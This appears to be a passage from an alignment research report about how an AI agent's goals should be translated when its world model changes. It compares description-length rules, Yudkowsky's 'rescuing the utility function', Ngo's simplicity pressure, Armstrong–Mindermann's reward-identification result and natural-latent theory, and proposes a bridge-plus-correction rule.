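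Colthurst's list mostly avoids the objection that meta-preferences need a vocabulary too and so only move the problem up a level. He defines smoothness and symmetry by what the agent's actions do, and simplicity by the length and speed of programs. An agent has the same actions after the shift and can run the same programs. However, preferences stated in those terms can't refer to beauty or purity, so they can rule out the staircase on the line from 0 to 99 but can't settle whether carbon-13 counts.

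Simplicity can also conflict with what the agent valued, as when symmetry favoured the goal of stopping in the middle of the line. Nothing in Colthurst's scheme justifies using simplicity to settle such conflicts. A short utility function tracks what the agent valued only insofar as the designer wanted the agent's values to extend that way.

### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that learning what a thing is made of shouldn't, by default, change how much we value it. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. By this default, they would value the motion, since that is what warmth always was, rather than despair that the universe contains no fundamental heat.

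Yudkowsky admits that consistency doesn't favour either response. An agent that has stopped valuing warmth doesn't want to value it again, and an agent that values moving particles is equally content with its values. He addresses people who haven't yet decided, and relies on their sense that it would be silly to value everything at zero. The shortest-utility rule does this whenever all the shared cases are worth 0.

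If Y inherits the value of X, then V(Y) = U(X) = U(φ(Y)), where the bridge φ maps Y to X. Yudkowsky's default therefore resembles the shortest-bridge rule, except that the bridge comes from physics. He also wants to reconcile old feelings with the new model while adding as little complexity as possible. This criterion counts only the added complexity, so it is closer to K(V | U) than to K(V).

Yudkowsky's own example of chili peppers and fireplaces is a hard case for the default. Suppose people had valued both as "heat" before learning how different they are. By default, they would now value two physical kinds of heat. But the discovery might instead change how they feel about one of them. As with the infected water, neither length rule can produce that change. Yudkowsky allows for it but gives no procedure for deciding when it should happen.

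Chimpanzees are a harder case for people who value persons and have only ever met humans and things like rocks. Suppose these people learn that a person is a brain with certain parts and abilities, and then they meet chimpanzees, which can plan and show empathy but lack human language. "Can plan" and "has language" both separate the humans they know from the rocks, and they are about equally short, so simplicity doesn't choose between them. Valuing what persons are made of doesn't settle which parts matter. Prediction error isn't much help either. The old model predicts that a chimpanzee will talk if it is a person and lie still if it is a thing. The second prediction may be worse, but the size of a prediction error is a strange basis for deciding how much a chimpanzee's life is worth.

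Yudkowsky also describes an option that neither rule has. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had built a moral theory around it. When they learned that caloric didn't exist, they could look for the closest thing to it, or they could go back to the feelings about warmth they had before the theory and translate those. He thinks the second is more appealing when a factual mistake produced the theory. An agent that has only U can't do this, because U doesn't record which of its values came from mistakes. For the person who wanted to reach the edge of the Earth, going back would mean asking why they wanted to. A commenter on the essay asks whether you should bring lemonade to someone who wants orange juice when there is none in the fridge. That depends on whether the person was thirsty, and whether the South Pole is an acceptable substitute for the edge seems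 to depend in the same way on why the person wanted to go there.

### Pressure towards simple goals

Richard Ngo forecasts what capable agents will do with their goals. He starts from the idea that more intelligent agents organise their beliefs around fewer, deeper principles. A park ranger who learns evolutionary theory still needs to remember facts about animals, but the theory now connects them. Ngo thinks goals come under the same pressure to simplify, because he sees no sharp line between having a goal and believing that something would be good. An agent that pursues a goal hard also keeps running into edge cases, and if it settles each one arbitrarily, the goal accumulates exceptions.

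Favoring simplicity could make an agent drop a faithful translation because it is complicated. People once thought air was a basic substance. It is actually about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon, so a goal about air has to specify what happens when the proportions or the pressure change. Ngo suggests that an agent might settle for "gas" instead. But an agent meant to keep a room supplied with air could then fill it with pure nitrogen.

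A commenter replied that only the description of the goal gets shorter. Suppose an AI picks a number from 1 to 10, and its goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. After becoming more intelligent, it describes the goal as picking an even number. It still picks from the same five numbers, so the goal hasn't changed. Another commenter pointed out that a dog's goals seem more complex than a paramecium's, and a person's more complex than a dog's, which is the opposite of what Ngo's argument would suggest.

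The even-number example works only while the numbers stop at 10. If the AI discovers the numbers from 11 to 20, the list excludes 12 but "even" includes it. The shorter description gave the old values in every old case and still led to a different goal, as the shortest-utility rule can. So the reply is right about shared cases, but Ngo's worry is about the other cases.

The strength of the pressure also depends on whether the agent keeps its old model. Ngo says that the edge of the Earth is very complicated to describe in a modern model, since the description needs different laws of physics and faked photographs from space. But an agent that keeps its old model can refer to the edge with a short description that calls U. The faithful goal needs a long description only if the agent throws the old model away, which its designers could prevent. In any case, Ngo predicts that goals will become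 simpler, not that the simpler goals will be the ones the agent's builders wanted.

### What the result about human preferences shows

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity can't identify a person's reward R from their behaviour π, where a planner p turns the reward into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. Three empty explanations fit any behaviour. The first combines a reward of 0 with a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. In the second, the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third uses the negative of that reward and a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

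For any planner and reward pair that fits, a short program can compute π by applying the planner to the reward, and another short program can turn π into any of the three empty explanations. If a language needs at most c extra bits for the conversion, each empty explanation is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. The same reasoning applies to reversing both the planner and the reward, which takes only a few bits. For example, someone who chooses tea over coffee may want tea and choose well, or may hate tea and always choose what they like least.

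Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the empty ones, though this is a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to quantify every bias, such as the seemingly stronger influence of an irrelevant number on what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. A critic on LessWrong objected that the shortest program for someone's behaviour might contain their real planner and reward, however complicated those are. He added that a similar argument would show that simplicity can't find the laws of physics, because a "law" could just list everything that ever happens. Armstrong answered that a sensible planner and reward also include how far each choice falls short of the best one, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal, and that this information takes extra bits. They didn't reach agreement, but the sign change doesn't depend on who is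 right.

Most of this doesn't carry over to an agent that already has U. Reversing the sign of U∘φ gives the wrong value for any shared case that isn't worth 0, and a goal of 0 fits only if all the shared cases are worth 0. The reason for the theorem does carry over. If only the combination of two parts has to fit the evidence, complexity can move freely between them. An agent that had to infer its builders' goal from their behaviour and then translate it would have three such parts: a planner, a goal and a bridge. The same problem can arise in a rule that combines the two length rules.

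### A bridge with a paid-for correction

The following rule is this report's own. It chooses φ and V together to minimise

K(φ) + K(V | U∘φ).

The bridge φ must match q on the shared cases. V must also give the old values there, except where the builders have said otherwise, and must fit anything they have said about other new states. The second term is the length of a correction, a program that can call the translated goal U∘φ. This term is zero if the translated goal is left unchanged, so the old values carry over by default, as Yudkowsky recommends.

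Anyone who has U and φ can compute U∘φ, so

K(V | U) ≤ K(φ) + K(V | U∘φ) + c.

The total is therefore one way of describing V given U, but it has to include a bridge. If the bridge didn't have to match q, the rule would allow a trivial bridge that sends every new state to the same old one, and the correction would have to supply all the differences in utility between new states. The rule would then differ little from the shortest-utility rule.

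If the builders have said nothing about the new states, the mixed rule gives the same answer as the shortest-bridge rule, because no correction is shorter than an empty one. On the line from 0 to 99, suppose the agent has matched new positions 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and each bridge returns a single old position. With lengths in the rough units used for carbon-13, the options are:

| Bridge | Correction | Units | New goal |
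|---|---|---|---|
| floor(y/10) | none | 4 | staircase |
| floor(y/10) | replace with y/10 | 4 + 3 | slope |
| floor(y/10) | add ½ at position 95 | 4 + 7 | staircase with one bump |

The agent starts with the staircase. If a builder says that position 95 is worth 9.5, the staircase no longer fits, and the agent switches to the slope because its description is four units shorter than the bump's. That one answer changes the value of 90 positions. It also makes position 99 worth 9.9, a value no bridge could produce because U never exceeds 9.

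The rule does worse if the agent has matched all 100 positions. V then has to keep the staircase's values everywhere except position 95, so the agent treats the builder's answer as a single exception. A two-part code that allowed for errors in the old values would reduce this problem, but it would require another assumption about how large the errors can be.

For the edge of the Earth, the options are:

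| Bridge | Correction | Units | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 − latitude | none | 3 | the South Pole |
| 90 − latitude | replace with 0 | 3 + 1 | nothing |
| min(90 − latitude, 125) | none | 5 | nothing |
| 90 − latitude | replace with altitude > 100 km | 3 + 3 | to go into space |

The agent heads for the South Pole, but this beats giving up by only one unit. If leaving the goal unchanged had carried a penalty of one unit, the two options would have tied. A gap this small is a reason to ask the builders whether the South Pole counts. If they say it doesn't, the agent gives up its goal. If they add that going into space would count, it adopts that goal, which is one of the replacements Ngo suggested.

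The mixed rule also handles water that carries cholera, which neither length rule can. The bridge still maps it to "clear water", but the builders' answers can justify the added length of a clause that makes infected water bad. However, because the rule chooses φ and V together, those answers can also influence the bridge, which may then be less suitable for other goals. To avoid this, the agent could choose the bridge first and then look for a correction. The rule also doesn't protect against a bridge that runs through the sensors, unless the builders know of some cases where the sensors are wrong.

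### Concepts that two models share

Recent theory on shared concepts is more informative about when a bridge exists than about how to choose one. The theorems in *Natural Latents* guarantee that one agent's concept is a function of another agent's variables. If the first agent has the old model and the second has the new one, this function maps the new model's variables to the old model's concept, as a bridge does.

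The theorems also give a necessary condition for a guaranteed translation. Suppose both agents agree on what they will observe in two parts of the world, and each has variables that fully explain how the parts are connected. A concept in one model is then guaranteed to have a translation only if each part alone determines it. This is because the other agent could use the first part itself as its explanation, and a concept that can't be read off that part would have no counterpart in such a model. Designers could apply this test before a shift if they can choose which concepts to write the goal in.

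The paper gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Suppose an agent's old concept is whether most flips in the first batch come up heads, and its new model describes only the bias. The second batch leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the old concept, so by the theorem the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. For a goal about getting mostly heads, the natural bridge therefore gives a near-certain answer for most coins and roughly even odds for fair ones.

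This supports using a bridge, but the theorem puts no limit on the bridge's length, so it doesn't support choosing the shortest one. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* makes a related case for translating concepts first. People express their values in their own high-level concepts, so to pursue those values, an AI has to find the same concepts in its own model and attach its goals to them.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation casts more doubt on plain description length. *Condensation and relevance* explains that compression mixes all the information together, while condensation also sorts it into separate pieces, so that a few pieces are enough to answer a typical question. A very short program for a model may have no part that corresponds to a single concept.

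*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) illustrates this with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. Another feeds a single block of random numbers through a neural network. A third has separate variables for the groups, the clusters and the clusters' shape. All three can describe the full set of points efficiently. The models are then compared on each subset of the points, by how far the total information in all the variables that affect the subset exceeds the information in the subset itself. Only the third model keeps this excess small for most subsets.

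If two models score perfectly on every subset, each concept in one, together with the broader concepts above it, is a function of the matching group in the other. Natural latents are a special case. A perfect score requires every variable to be recoverable from any single observation it affects, which is rarely true. In the example, one point gives a fairly accurate but inexact estimate of its cluster's centre, so even the third model falls short of a perfect score.

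*Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers the case where the scores aren't perfect. Under some conditions, the concepts of two models still match one-to-one. Under weaker conditions, a few concepts in one model together determine each concept in the other. For a walker who steps left or right at random, one model might record the position at step 500 and another the positions at steps 480 and 520. If the second model is the new one, it can only estimate the old quantity, typically to within about three steps. A goal about the position at step 500 would then need a bridge that returns probabilities.

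It is still unclear how the conditions that make concepts match relate to compression, which the same survey lists as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the theory gives no reason to expect either the shortest bridge or the shortest utility function to respect the concepts two models share.
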